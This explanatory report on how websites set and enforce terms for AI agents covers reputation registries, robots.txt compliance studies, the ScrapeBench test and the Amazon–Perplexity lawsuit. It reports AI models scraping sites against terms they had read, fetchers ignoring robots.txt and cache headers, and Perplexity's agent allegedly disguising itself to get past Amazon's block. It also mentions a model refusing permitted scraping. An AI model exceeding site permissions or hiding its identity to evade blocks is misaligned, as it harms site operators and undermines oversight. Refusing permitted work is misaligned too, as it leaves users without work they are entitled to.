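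The requirement for evidence would be hard to apply. Xiong and colleagues say that an effective check would have to confirm that the payment went to the rated agent's registered account. They looked up the payments for 669 ratings on Base by reference number, and for 668 of those ratings the money had gone into the shared escrow account instead. The check would have rejected all 668, including any from real customers. The platform could solve this by publishing which agent each payment was for, though that would further reduce privacy.

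Some projects had made similar changes for their own users by the time of the study. Nuwa, for instance, uses a modified version of the registry that limits ratings to between 0 and 100. Such changes don't affect ratings in the main registry, so an agent's score may depend on which version the reader consults.

*Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)*, a third-party proposal to extend the standard, would combine an agent's scores from several blockchains and give more weight to long records than short ones. An agent with one rating would have its score halved, while one with at least 1,024 would get full credit. But 1,024 false ratings would cost about $2.76 at the median price on Base, so this rule gives little protection unless something else limits false reviewers. TAP also includes penalties that stay on an agent's record, which would be harder to offset with cheap positive ratings.

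In a later part of the *ERC-8004* discussion, the builders of an add-on called AgentBond describe a way to back ratings with money. An agent deposits money before it accepts a job, and the customer receives the deposit if the agent fails. Reviewers settle disputes by a two-out-of-three majority. AgentBond would then base an agent's reputation on completed jobs and lost deposits instead of opinions. The builders claim that nobody can fake such a record because every event in it is a financial transaction, but an operator could hire its own agent and mark the jobs as completed, although this would tie up its money and cost it fees. AgentBond was running only on a test network, where the currency has no real value.

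### Checks by third parties

The validation registry was supposed to provide stronger evidence than ratings. According to Quicknode's *Contract addresses + ABIs* (2026), it was running only on test networks on 26 April, while a working group decided how to handle attestation from secure hardware. Xiong and colleagues found no working version on the three main blockchains by 13 May. The trial so far has therefore tested ratings but not validation, which ERC-8004's designers intended for jobs with more at stake.

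Validation would suit calculations well, because a checker can repeat them and compare the results. It would suit the scheduling agent's job less well, because only the clinic can confirm that the agent got Pratt a slot and passed on her deposit. A checker could ask the clinic and record the answer, but readers would then have to trust the checker. *ERC-8294*, a draft extension, warns that a single checker might take a bribe or collude with the agent. It would let a network of independent checkers do the checking instead.

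### Whether agents would use good ratings well

Reliable ratings would help only if the agents that read them chose sensibly. The blockchain records who wrote each rating but not who read it, so it can't be used to tell whether false praise ever won an agent a customer. Xiong and colleagues leave financial losses to future work. OB-David found that more active agents tended to have better reputations on Ethereum, but suggested that this may be because they had more chances to collect feedback.

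The records also can't show whether a language model would give three ratings from known clinics more weight than a thousand from accounts opened yesterday. Researchers could test this by offering a model the same two scheduling agents many times, changing only the ratings and the information about the reviewers, and counting how often it picks the agent that keeps its appointments.

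## How can a website set terms for agents, and do agents keep them?

The clinic can set its own terms without other people's ratings. It can publish a request, such as "please stay out of the patient pages", which takes almost no effort but which operators can ignore. Or it can program its server to refuse whatever it doesn't allow. This also works on operators that would ignore a request, provided the server can tell their agents from welcome visitors.

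### Ways to ask

The oldest kind of request is robots.txt, a text file at a fixed address on a website. The clinic's file might read:

```
User-agent: *
Disallow: /patients

User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /
```

In the first two lines, the site asks automated programs in general to stay out of the patient pages. In the last two, it asks GPTBot, which collects text for OpenAI, to fetch nothing. RFC 9309, the IETF's standard for the file, describes such rules as "not a form of access authorization", as quoted by TinyFish, a company that writes about web agents. A program can skip the file, or read it and ignore its rules.

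The file also cannot express a condition such as "signed agents may book". If the clinic disallowed its appointments page, agents that obey the file would stay away and the others would take the slots.

An IETF working group is developing a more precise vocabulary for what AI companies may do with a page's content, but progress has been slow. One draft defines the preferences and another explains how to attach them to web pages. Both were due in August 2026, but IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)* lists the second as expired. The latest version of the first, Keller and Thomson's *AI Preference Vocabulary* (2026), says that its contents do not reflect the group's consensus. According to an IETF meeting summary, the chairs proposed a pared-back version after an earlier attempt to agree on the text failed. The group isn't designing a way to enforce the preferences. Its work concerns how AI models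 are developed and used, so even a finished standard would probably not help the clinic say who may book.

Terms of service can cover anything, including booking and payment, but they are written for people. *terms.txt* (2026) proposes a file in which a site would state its conditions for consent and payment in a form that software can read. It argues that websites are using robots.txt as a licence, although robots.txt can only express a preference. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) lists other proposals, including permission manifests and access terms with signed receipts. A receipt would at least let the clinic prove that an agent had seen its terms.

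A site can also set terms during a visit. If an agent sends requests too quickly, the clinic's server can reply with the code 429, meaning "Too Many Requests", and add a Retry-After header with the number of seconds to wait. The server withholds the page, but it relies on the agent to slow down. The clinic can use another header, Cache-Control, to state how long others may reuse a copy of a page.

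### Agents that a user has sent

Most arguments about robots.txt concern crawlers, which collect pages in bulk for search indexes or AI training. Pratt's assistant may fetch a single page because she has just asked about the clinic's opening hours. OpenAI says in its documentation that "robots.txt rules may not apply" to its ChatGPT-User fetcher because a person initiates the visits. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (Chen, Canini and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with Anthropic, which says that its bots respect robots.txt and makes no exception for visits that a user requests.

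OpenAI's position has some merit. Pratt could open the page herself in her browser, which doesn't read robots.txt. If a site can refuse the software she chooses to read with, people who depend on such software lose the most.

But Chen, Canini and their co-authors found that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI sometimes use pages fetched for one customer to answer another's questions. A copy that serves many customers is more like a crawler's copy than a page in Pratt's browser. The argument for an exemption is stronger when the assistant makes a booking, because nobody else can use the result.

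Few sites use robots.txt to disallow fetchers sent by users. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) found that 6.5% of the sites it examined disallowed ChatGPT-User and 6.1% disallowed Claude-Web, which it treated as Anthropic's equivalent. A larger share disallowed GPTBot, including 13.4% of the 100,000 most popular sites and 25.2% of the top thousand.

### What compliance tests have found

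*Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025) compared how bots behaved under three kinds of rule. One set a pause between requests, another limited the addresses bots could visit, and the third banned them from the site. The table gives each bot's compliance score as a percentage.

| Bot | Pause | Limited addresses | Full ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-User (OpenAI) | 91.0 | 13.1 | 100 |
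| GPTBot (OpenAI) | 63.4 | 30.5 | 100 |
| ClaudeBot (Anthropic) | 48.0 | 100 | 100 |
| PerplexityBot (Perplexity) | 93.3 | 90.0 | 20.2 |
| Applebot (Apple) | 84.1 | 44.4 | 4.3 |
| Bytespider (ByteDance) | 39.8 | 0 | 2.8 |

A complete ban worked on OpenAI's and Anthropic's bots but hardly at all on Apple's, although Apple promises to follow robots.txt. Some scores may rest on very little traffic, because a bot needed only five visits under each rule to be included. The study also identified bots by the names they gave, so an impostor calling itself Applebot would have lowered Apple's score, and a bot posing as a browser would have been missed.

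The study recorded a promise from OpenAI that ChatGPT-User would follow robots.txt. By autumn 2026, OpenAI's documentation no longer made that promise, and its software did not follow the file. Between 15 September and 10 November, Chen, Canini and colleagues asked AI services questions about pages on two websites they had built for the purpose. They put a tag in each page's address so they could recognise a visitor even if it hid its name.

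Anthropic's fetcher had requested robots.txt within the previous hour for 99.9% of its page visits. OpenAI's never requested it. The researchers saw no request that they could attribute to xAI, but they may have missed one, because xAI's fetcher uses the names of ordinary browsers and they couldn't put a tag in the address of robots.txt. Their paper concludes that OpenAI and xAI don't honour the file. That goes slightly beyond what the researchers tested, because the files on both sites allowed everything. Still, a fetcher can obey the file only if it or another of the company's programs reads it.

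The researchers also sent replies with a ten-second Retry-After header. No service waited ten seconds and then tried again. OpenAI's and Anthropic's fetchers did not retry at all after a 429 (too many requests), which spares the server just as well. OpenAI's did retry too early after a 503 (server temporarily unavailable). xAI's fetcher typically sent six overlapping requests for each question, whether or not there had been an error.

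The companies also mostly did not follow websites' requests about stored copies. OpenAI reused a page for about half an hour under all 19 header settings the researchers tried. xAI never fetched a page again during that test, which lasted up to 80 minutes, even when the header said not to store it. From 17 October, Anthropic fetched pages with that header again on the test sites, but it continued to reuse pages marked "private". The clinic should therefore never put a patient's details at an address that opens without a login.

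#### Agents that read the terms and break them

*ScrapeBench* (Imperial, Slate and Kolt, 2026) tested whether an agent will refuse its own user's request because a site's terms forbid it, which server logs can't show. It covered 1,895 of the most visited websites, of which 1,626 prohibited scraping, the automated copying of content, in their terms of service or robots.txt. The researchers gave six AI models a tool for fetching pages and told them to scrape each site's landing page. A model complied with a prohibition if it fetched no ordinary page from that site.

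They repeated the test with different instructions. A separate group of 180 people decided whether to press a button to scrape each site. The table shows how often the models and the people complied.

| | Plain request | Links to the site's rules | Rules pasted in, with a strong legal warning | Told to ignore the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Near 0 | 41.5% | 85.9% | 99.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Near 0 | 16.6% | 85.7% | 41.6% |
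| GPT-5.2 | Near 0 | 14.2% | 60.6% | 11.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | Near 0 | 4.7% | 62.7% | 9.5% |
| Grok 4.2 | 11% | 7.9% | 59.7% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3 Max | Near 0 | 7.6% | 13.8% | 1.7% |
| People | 48.9% | 57.3% | 65.1% | Not tested |

The models often broke the rules even after reading them. When GPT-5.2 had links to the rules, it opened every robots.txt file and 82.8% of the terms of service, but it complied only 14.2% of the time. Imperial and colleagues examined 1,260 violations and found a stated reason in 535. In about 70% of those, the model had seen that robots.txt allowed scraping and disregarded the terms of service. This mistake is easy to make because 1,024 of the 1,626 sites stated their prohibition only in the terms.

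Claude probably reached 99.7% because it was reacting to the instruction to ignore the rules. With that instruction, it also refused 98.5% of requests for sites that had no prohibition. People were similarly cautious, declining to scrape 38.9% of the sites that allowed it even with the plain request.

The test is strict, since it counts a single fetch of a public home page as a violation, and newer models may do better. Still, the results suggest that the clinic shouldn't rely on an agent to find a prohibition in its terms and act on it. Users are unlikely to paste a website's terms into their requests, but an operator's software could do it for them. Imperial and colleagues suggest that model providers should perhaps be required to take such measures. They also warn that someone could paste in false terms, because most of the models stopped checking the real ones once they were given a text.

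### Rules that a server can enforce

A firewall is software that examines each request before it reaches the website and can admit, slow or block it. Cloudflare used signals to try to steer AI crawlers away from outdated pages in its own documentation, but the crawlers made 4.8 million visits in 30 days and read outdated pages as often as current ones. Cloudflare then introduced a feature that enforces its preference by redirecting verified training crawlers to the current pages.

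Since July 2026, all of Cloudflare's customers have been able to set separate rules for search bots, training bots and agents, according to Cloudflare's *Your site, your rules* (2026). On domains that joined after 15 September, Cloudflare by default blocks training bots and agents from pages with advertisements but allows search bots. Cloudflare's *Say it once* describes a feature that copies a site owner's firewall choices into robots.txt, so that honest bots can learn what the firewall will block before they request it.

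A firewall can apply a rule only to visitors it recognises. xAI's fetcher identified itself as a browser and connected from more than a thousand networks, so a rule against "Grok" would have missed it. Lee and Elmore describe harsher measures that Cloudflare planned for suspicious bots, including random refusals, endless mazes of generated pages and fake prices. If a firewall mistook Pratt's assistant for a scraper, a fake page could send her to the clinic on the wrong day. Since AI services share stored pages among customers, the same page might mislead other patients too.

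Even an ordinary refusal can last longer than the site intends. In tests by Chen, Canini and colleagues, Anthropic's service had stored a page's failure and still reported the page as broken up to about 11 hours after the researchers repaired it. A clinic that blocks an assistant by mistake at nine in the morning may lose that assistant's bookings for the whole day, even if it soon fixes the error.

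### A policy for the clinic

The clinic's server could apply four tiers, each of which includes the permissions of the ones above it.

| Visitor | What it may do | What the server checks | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsigned | Read opening hours, prices and other public pages | Only the rate of requests | One page every five seconds, then a 429 |
| Signed service | See free slots | A valid signature from a service that the clinic hasn't blocked | 60 look-ups an hour for each service |
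| Signed agent with delegated authority | Book, move or cancel an appointment | A signature that covers the message, and the patient's current permission for that act | Two future appointments for each patient |
| Agent that asks for medical records | Read the records the patient has named | All of the above, plus the patient's approval on her own phone | One approval for each request |

Ordinary code should apply these rules, just as it should check signatures, and it should return a reason with each refusal. If Pratt hasn't given her assistant permission, the code could reply with what is missing and the clinic's phone number, which the assistant can pass on to her.

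Most patients who visit the site themselves fall into the first tier, but they can still book by logging in or ringing the clinic. Pratt's nephew can also ring, as his home-made agent may have a signature but isn't backed by a service the clinic knows.

The clinic would need to adjust the limits as it used them. Sixty look-ups an hour is more than enough for Fernhill if it has ten patients in town, but far too few if it has a thousand. The clinic could raise the limit for services whose look-ups often lead to appointments that patients keep.

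### How much risk to accept

The tiers follow from a simple calculation. Let *B* be what the clinic gains if it deals with an honest agent, *L* what it loses if the agent acts in bad faith, and *p* the chance of bad faith. On average, dealing with the agent brings the clinic

(1 − *p*) × *B* − *p* × *L*

Refusing brings nothing. Dealing is better when the expression is above zero, which means that *B* must be greater than *p* × (*B* + *L*). The clinic should therefore deal only if

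*p* < *B* / (*B* + *L*)

The sums in this table are invented, in pounds.

| Request | *B* | *L* | Deal if the chance of bad faith is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the opening hours | 1 | 0.05 | 95% |
| See free slots | 10 | 5 | 67% |
| Book an appointment | 40 | 60 | 40% |
| Read medical records | 40 | 2,000 | 2% |

The clinic loses so little by showing its opening hours that it can show them to nearly anyone. It can accept a booking even if a third of similar bookings turn out to be false. Before it releases a record, it needs to be almost certain that the request is honest, even though an honest request for a record is worth no more than a booking.

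An agent that fails the test can pass if *p* or *L* is reduced. Better proof of who sent it reduces *p*, and a limit or a deposit reduces *L*. If the clinic takes a £25 deposit and keeps it when nobody turns up, a false booking costs the clinic £35 instead of £60, and the threshold rises from 40% to 53%.

The clinic can also estimate *p* from experience, though much faster for some requests than for others. If 40% of a service's bookings were false, six honest ones in a row would happen less than 5% of the time, so six honest bookings are fair evidence that the rate is below 40%. For a threshold of 2%, the clinic would need 149 honest requests in a row. Both numbers hold only if the next request resembles the earlier ones, and a thief could behave well 149 times to get at something valuable.

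The clinic should also include other people's losses in *L*. If someone steals Pratt's medical history, the clinic may face a complaint, but she suffers most of the harm. Counting that harm as another £18,000 would lower the threshold to 0.2%. An honest mistake can cost as much as a fraud, so *p* should cover both.

The clinic also gives up *B* each time it turns away an honest agent. News publishers that blocked AI crawlers through robots.txt lost about 7% of their weekly traffic within six weeks, according to research from Rutgers and Wharton reported by PPC Land. A clinic's loss could be quite different, because it would be turning away assistants acting for patients rather than crawlers.

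### Cloudflare's checks on conduct

The clinic can't estimate *p* for a service it has never dealt with, but Cloudflare may have seen that service on thousands of other websites. On 16 October 2026, Cloudflare described a system that monitors how its Verified bots behave after the company has approved them. Cloudflare already runs the system internally, but customers can't use it yet. *Cloudflare Verified bots face trust scores for ignoring site rules* (Rijo, 2026) describes it in detail.

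According to AiSeek's *Cloudflare adds ongoing behavior checks to Verified Bot status* (2026), Cloudflare compares a bot's requests with each site's robots.txt, using the rules in RFC 9309. It also records whether the bot slows down, pauses or continues at the same rate after a site replies with a 429.

These observations place the bot in a "trust band", a range that shows how consistently it respects sites' preferences and what behaviour led to the assessment. Cloudflare distinguishes this trust, which a bot builds up over time, from the risk that one request is harmful. A single bad request therefore shouldn't ruin a bot's standing, and a bot can recover from a low band.

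A bot that keeps ignoring sites' rules will move to a lower band. Cloudflare plans to publish the bands on Radar, its public statistics site, and later to let each customer choose the band below which its site treats bots differently. The company has given no date for this. AiSeek reports that Cloudflare has also not specified a score range, an observation period or a result for any particular bot. For now, nobody outside Cloudflare can tell how many Verified bots misbehave, or whether the bands predict anything useful.

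Until now, the main penalty has been removal from the list. Cloudflare removed Perplexity's bot in 2025, after reporting that Perplexity had sought pages on sites that had opted out and then tried to get around their blocks. Removal can hurt a bot's operator, since the status "increasingly determines" whether sites on the network can easily admit the bot, according to Cloudflare's *BotBase for Operators*. The bands would allow milder penalties and might help catch such behaviour sooner.

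User-sent fetchers will be hard to rate. Cloudflare includes user-driven agents among its Verified bots, which must obey robots.txt to qualify. If it applies that condition to ChatGPT-User, a fetcher that never requests the file is bound to break some sites' rules and should end up in a low band. If it exempts such fetchers, the clinic will learn little from the band about the visitors it most wants to know about.

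The 429 test has a similar weakness for these fetchers. ChatGPT-User may stop making requests for one patient's question after a 429, then send a request for somebody else's question a second later. Whether that counts as slowing down depends on whether Cloudflare looks at requests for one user or for the whole service. A single band would also cover every user of the service, just as its signature does.

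### Conduct compared with ratings

A trust band is a reputation based on observation, whereas ERC-8004 scores reflect whatever reviewers choose to submit. Nobody can improve a band by submitting top marks from a thousand accounts. Customers also don't have to do anything to supply the data, and every bot faces the same two tests.

An operator could still try to pad its record. Suppose a bot breaks the rules in 1,000 of its 10,000 requests, or 10%. If the operator sends another 90,000 rule-abiding requests to its own websites, the share drops to 1%. Cloudflare could prevent this by limiting how much any one site contributes to the record, similar to the limits researchers have recommended for reviewers.

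An operator can also break a site's terms under another name. Cloudflare reported that after sites blocked Perplexity's declared crawler, the company fetched pages under a generic browser name. A system that grades Verified bots will record such visits against Perplexity only if Cloudflare can show who made them. Grading may even encourage operators to run one well-behaved bot to earn good grades and use another for everything else.

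Observation is also limited to what passes through the network. Cloudflare can see that an assistant requested pages slowly, but not that it gave a false date of birth or that nobody came to the appointment on Thursday. The clinic needs its own records or reports from other clinics to learn those facts. It could reasonably show more free slots to an assistant with a good band, but the band would be a poor reason to open a medical record.

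Cloudflare sells the tools that act on these measurements. It says on its sales page for Cloudflare Bot and Agent Management that "nobody sees more AI crawlers and agents". Seeing so much traffic is a good reason to take its data seriously, but it also means that few others can check the data. Critics at Agent Community object that Cloudflare is "the validator, the policy engine, and the analytics plane". An operator with a low band may also be one of Cloudflare's customers or competitors.

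None of this shows that Cloudflare's measurements are biased. Once the bands are public, researchers could test the measurements fairly cheaply by building websites with real prohibitions in robots.txt, counting each Verified bot's violations, and comparing the counts with the bands. Cloudflare could make the comparison more useful by publishing the number of requests it observed from each bot and the share that broke a rule.

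## May a website refuse an agent that its own customer has sent?

The clinic can turn away a scraper without losing a patient, but Joan Pratt's assistant acts for an existing patient. She is entitled to use her patient account, and she chose the assistant. If the clinic refuses all agents, she may not see why its preference should outweigh hers.

Amazon and the AI company Perplexity have been fighting over this question in American courts since November 2025. In August 2026, an appeals court held that Perplexity probably didn't break anti-hacking law when customers used its assistant in Amazon's shop against Amazon's wishes. The court did not hold that Amazon has to let the assistant in.

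### Amazon's complaint

Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with an optional AI assistant that can find products and buy them through the user's own Amazon account. About a year before the lawsuit, Amazon reportedly asked Perplexity to stop using agents in its shop (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Perplexity agreed, but started again when it released Comet. Amazon detected and blocked the assistant at first. Perplexity then allegedly disguised it to get past the block (Wu, 2026, *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*).

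In a letter to Perplexity on 31 October, Amazon (2025) accused the company of making security risks harder to manage by deliberately preventing Amazon from recognising Comet's agent. Amazon also objected that Perplexity's terms gave Perplexity broad rights to collect customers' passwords, payment methods and shopping histories but disclaimed any responsibility for data security. It also complained that the agent made shopping worse, for example by not offering to add a product to an existing delivery.

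Amazon sued within days. The dispute centred on Perplexity's decision not to give the assistant its own user-agent string, the line of text that identifies a program to a website. As a result, the assistant looked like an ordinary customer to Amazon's servers. Amazon could easily have blocked it if it had used a distinct string, which is presumably why Perplexity didn't give it one.

The lawsuit relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main American anti-hacking law, and on a similar Californian law. To win under the CFAA, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, Amazon would have to prove five things about Perplexity:

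1. It intentionally accessed a computer.
2. It did so without authorisation, or went beyond the authorisation it had.
3. It obtained information that way.
4. The information came from a protected computer, a category that includes computers used in interstate commerce.
5. It caused losses of at least $5,000 within a year.

### A ban that never took effect

On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. The order barred Perplexity from using AI agents to enter the protected parts of Amazon's site, and from using or creating Amazon accounts for that purpose. According to eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*, Perplexity also had to destroy the Amazon data it had obtained and certify that it had complied.

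Chesney followed a 2016 decision, *Facebook v. Power Ventures*. Power ran a rival social network, and Facebook users had let it into their accounts. Facebook told Power to stop, but Power continued. The appeals court held that the users' permission was not enough once Facebook had withdrawn its own. Chesney found that Amazon's customers had permitted the assistant to enter their accounts, but Amazon had not. No court had applied this reasoning to AI agents before, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026).

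The judge delayed the order for seven days so that Perplexity could appeal. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, then suspended the order until it had heard the appeal (Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026)).

At the hearing in June, one of the judges, Eric Tung, suggested that the user might be like someone who gives Perplexity a key, which Perplexity itself then uses to enter Amazon's computers, according to a news report carried by Stockopedia. Another judge, John Hinderaker, remarked that nobody had written the 1986 law with AI in mind.

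### Who entered Amazon's computers?

The three judges decided the appeal on 4 August, in an opinion by Milan Smith. Their answer depended on how Comet works, which Ropes & Gray and Cooley both describe:

1. The shopper asks the assistant to find, say, a desk lamp on Amazon.
2. The assistant takes screenshots of her browser window and sends them from her computer to Perplexity's servers.
3. Perplexity's servers analyse the screenshots and send back instructions on where to go next.
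4. The browser on her computer follows the instructions and sends the requests to Amazon.

Perplexity's servers therefore never communicate directly with Amazon's, but act like a friend who tells the shopper over the phone which button to press.

The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorisation, and the judges read "whoever" as a person or company. They said the assistant, however advanced, "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", so it can't be the one that accesses Amazon's computers. They concluded that the shopper gains access, with the assistant's help, and that Perplexity doesn't enter Amazon's servers merely by receiving screenshots and sending instructions. Amazon was therefore unlikely to prove the first of the five points, and the judges didn't rule on the rest.

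#### The earlier cases

The panel relied on *Van Buren v. United States*, a 2021 Supreme Court decision, for the meaning of "access". A police sergeant had looked up a licence plate for money, which his department's policy forbade. The Supreme Court held that he hadn't broken the CFAA, because he was allowed to use the database and the policy limited only his reasons for using it. It described access as entering a computer system or a part of one, such as a file or database. The panel asked who had entered Amazon's computers in this sense.

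*Power Ventures* was the harder precedent because its facts look so similar. The judges didn't overrule it, but they pointed out that the earlier court had assumed that Power accessed Facebook's computers and had mostly analyzed whether Power had permission. Power's own systems had also caused messages to go out on Facebook, whereas Comet's requests come from the user's machine.

The judges also compared Comet with the browser extension in *Meta v. BrandTotal*, which only collected data that Meta had already sent to the user's computer. They accepted that Comet's assistant does more, since it moves around the site and can place orders. But the maker's own servers did not contact the site in either case.

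#### Doubts about a criminal law

The CFAA carries criminal penalties, so the judges applied the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve real ambiguity in a criminal law in the defendant's favour. They reasoned that if Perplexity were a hacker, a customer who asked it to buy a lamp might be guilty of helping it, and they thought it unlikely that Congress meant to expose shoppers to prosecution.

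The Californian law defines access more broadly and also covers anyone who causes it. The judges still reached the same result, because they held that this law also concerns the person behind the access. This reasoning seems weaker than the rest, because Perplexity's instructions do help cause the requests that reach Amazon.

Amazon also failed to show that it would suffer serious harm without the ban. The judges found its evidence of security risks limited and its evidence of a worse shopping experience weak. They expected customers who got a poor result to blame the assistant they had chosen. Smith wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology" (MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026)).

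All this was a prediction about who would win, based on the evidence so far. The case itself went back to the lower court.

### What Amazon did next

Later in August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless" (Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). The court refused on 10 September.

On 21 September, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies more on contract law (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). The complaint also accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. The judges limited their decision to the record before them, so a false statement about how Comet works could reopen the question of access.

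The evening before, Amazon had started blocking Muse, Meta's new assistant. Customers who sent Muse to shop there saw a notice that an unauthorised AI agent was violating Amazon's Conditions of Use, "to which our customers have agreed". Amazon had first asked Meta to remove Amazon from Muse, and Meta had declined. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reported that Amazon also plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents.

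Amazon's objections to Muse resemble those it made to Comet. It told reporters that Muse doesn't identify itself, appears to store customers' login details, and copies data from their accounts. When Meta launched Muse, it said the agent can use passwords and payment methods from secure storage without seeing them. Meta didn't respond to reporters' requests for comment on the block.

### Amazon's case and Perplexity's

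Amazon's best argument is that shopping agents should operate openly. Its spokesperson compared them to food delivery apps, which deal openly with restaurants and accept a restaurant's decision not to take part. A shop that can't tell a customer from a program can't watch for faults that affect only programs, or warn the customer that her password may be at risk. It also can't tell which company to call if an agent starts ordering the wrong goods. The shop has these problems whether or not the customer has given the agent permission.

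The shop also has an interest in how it presents its goods. Amazon arranges its pages around each customer's history, and it complains that agents bypass this. But it also earns money from advertisements on those pages, and SiliconANGLE suggested that tens of billions of dollars in advertising might be the real reason for the dispute, since a targeted advertisement is useless if no human sees it. Perplexity told the appeals court that Amazon was stifling competition to promote its own AI tools and "bombard" users with advertisements (Atkins, 2026, *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*).

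Amazon also sends agents to other retailers' sites. Wu cites its "Buy for Me" feature, which completes purchases on those sites, and a report that some brands were upset to find their products included without their permission. This weakens any claim that an agent always needs the site's agreement, though Amazon's security concerns may still be valid.

Perplexity argued that using its assistant is no different from using Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a shopper's address and card number at the checkout. Amazon can't prosecute Apple for that, and few people would want it to. The comparison works when the assistant carries out a purchase the shopper has chosen, but less well when the assistant does the choosing, because Safari doesn't send pictures of the page to Apple to work out what to buy.

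Civil-liberties groups supported Perplexity because they feared the effect on other tools. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, filed a brief with Mozilla and others (EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026)). The judges wrote that this brief explained the system most clearly. Commenting on the ruling, EFF said that large companies too often use the CFAA to bully developers of helpful tools, and that even people who only write such tools ask its lawyers about the risk. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which filed a brief with the American Civil Liberties Union, called the ruling a win for users' control and for the journalists and researchers who study online platforms. Without the ruling, a journalist who uses software to record what a platform shows its users might commit a crime whenever the platform objects.

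These arguments are persuasive against using criminal law, but they don't justify concealment. A shopper can choose her own assistant without the assistant posing as her. However, a site can block an assistant that identifies itself honestly, as many sites did when researchers' software called itself ChatGPT-User. As long as identifying an agent gets it blocked, its maker has a reason not to identify it, and the August ruling doesn't remove that reason.

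### Agents that run on a company's servers

The ruling covers one design, and the judges expressly left open whether Perplexity might, on different facts, control the assistant so closely that Perplexity itself enters Amazon's servers. Many agents already work differently. ChatGPT's agent, for example, sends its requests to websites from a virtual computer that OpenAI provides. The program is still a tool, but it is much easier to argue that OpenAI is using it to enter the website's servers.

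If the clinic were in California, this could oddly leave Fernhill, a company the clinic can identify and telephone, in more legal danger than Pratt's nephew, a hobbyist it knows nothing about. Suppose the clinic tells both to keep their agents away, and both carry on. The nephew's agent runs on a laptop at home, so on the ruling's reasoning a person in the family is accessing the clinic's site, probably with Pratt's permission. Fernhill's assistant runs in a data centre, so a court might well find that Fernhill is accessing the site. The court would then have to consider *Power Ventures*, under which Pratt's permission isn't enough.

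Two legal scholars have made proposals that would avoid this by asking whom the agent serves. In *AI Agents and the CFAA* (2026), the law professor Orin Kerr argues that someone who uses another person's login is authorised if, and only if, they are acting as that person's agent. He compares this to a man who gives an employee his house key so that she can feed his pets. She may go in to do that, but not to hold a party.

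Wu builds on Kerr's idea. He proposes that courts presume that a company whose agent follows a user's directions shares the user's right of access, wherever the agent runs. A site could rebut this by showing that the company had used the visit for its own purposes. If Fernhill's assistant logs in to book Pratt's appointment, it shares her right of access. If it also copies the clinic's free slots into a booking guide that Fernhill sells, Fernhill is using that part of the visit for its own purposes.

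The clinic would find this test hard to apply because it doesn't see what Pratt asked for. Wu replies that it can examine the requests that reached its servers and find out the rest in court. A signed delegation listing what Pratt permitted would be quicker and cheaper. Wu's test also fits poorly with *Power Ventures*, which is still the law in the Ninth Circuit. He finds some support in a 2018 decision of the same court about Rimini, a company that downloaded support files for Oracle's customers. Rimini used automated tools that Oracle's terms prohibited, but the court held that this didn't violate the California law because the customers were entitled to the files.

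The judges also did not consider an agent that acts with little direction. Comet's user asks for a lamp and the assistant looks for one. Somebody could instead tell an agent to keep the house supplied and then give it no further instructions for a year. She did start the agent, but it would be a stretch to say that she enters Amazon's site each time it goes there to buy soap.

Courts outside the Ninth Circuit may disagree with this, because its decisions don't bind them. It was the first federal appeals court to rule on agents and the CFAA, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026).

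### What a refusal can still achieve

The judges said in a footnote that their decision doesn't impair Amazon's ability to regulate access through its terms of service. A site that wants to keep agents out therefore has several options.

| Measure | Whom it affects | Position after the ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Technical block | The agent, and the customer who sent it | The ruling doesn't forbid it, but the site must be able to recognise the agent |
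| Closing the account | The customer | Amazon's terms allow it |
| Claim for breach of contract | Anyone who agreed to the terms | Still available |
| Other civil claims, such as unfair competition or interference with property | Mainly the agent's company | Undecided |
| Anti-hacking law | Whoever accesses the site | Unlikely to succeed against Perplexity on these facts; undecided for agents on a company's servers |

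Losing a contract claim can be expensive. The Ninth Circuit held in 2022 that the data company hiQ probably hadn't broken the CFAA when it scraped public profiles from LinkedIn. The lower court then found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, partly by using fake profiles. According to Ropes & Gray, the case ended with a permanent injunction against hiQ and $500,000 in damages.

But hiQ had itself agreed to LinkedIn's terms. Amazon's customers have agreed to its terms, while Perplexity may not have. Amazon can therefore enforce the contract most easily against its own customers, the people it least wants to upset. Wu found nothing in the record to suggest that Amazon had closed any customer's account for using Comet.

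A claim against the company would probably need another legal basis. In comments published with *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026), the law professor Eric Goldman recalls Ticketmaster's 2007 case against RMG. Ticket brokers used RMG's software to buy up seats for popular concerts. As Goldman understands the facts, the brokers ran the software, but RMG routed their requests through many network addresses so that Ticketmaster would block fewer of them. Ticketmaster won on several grounds. A company that disguises its customers' agent may be open to similar claims, even if its customers are the ones who enter the site.

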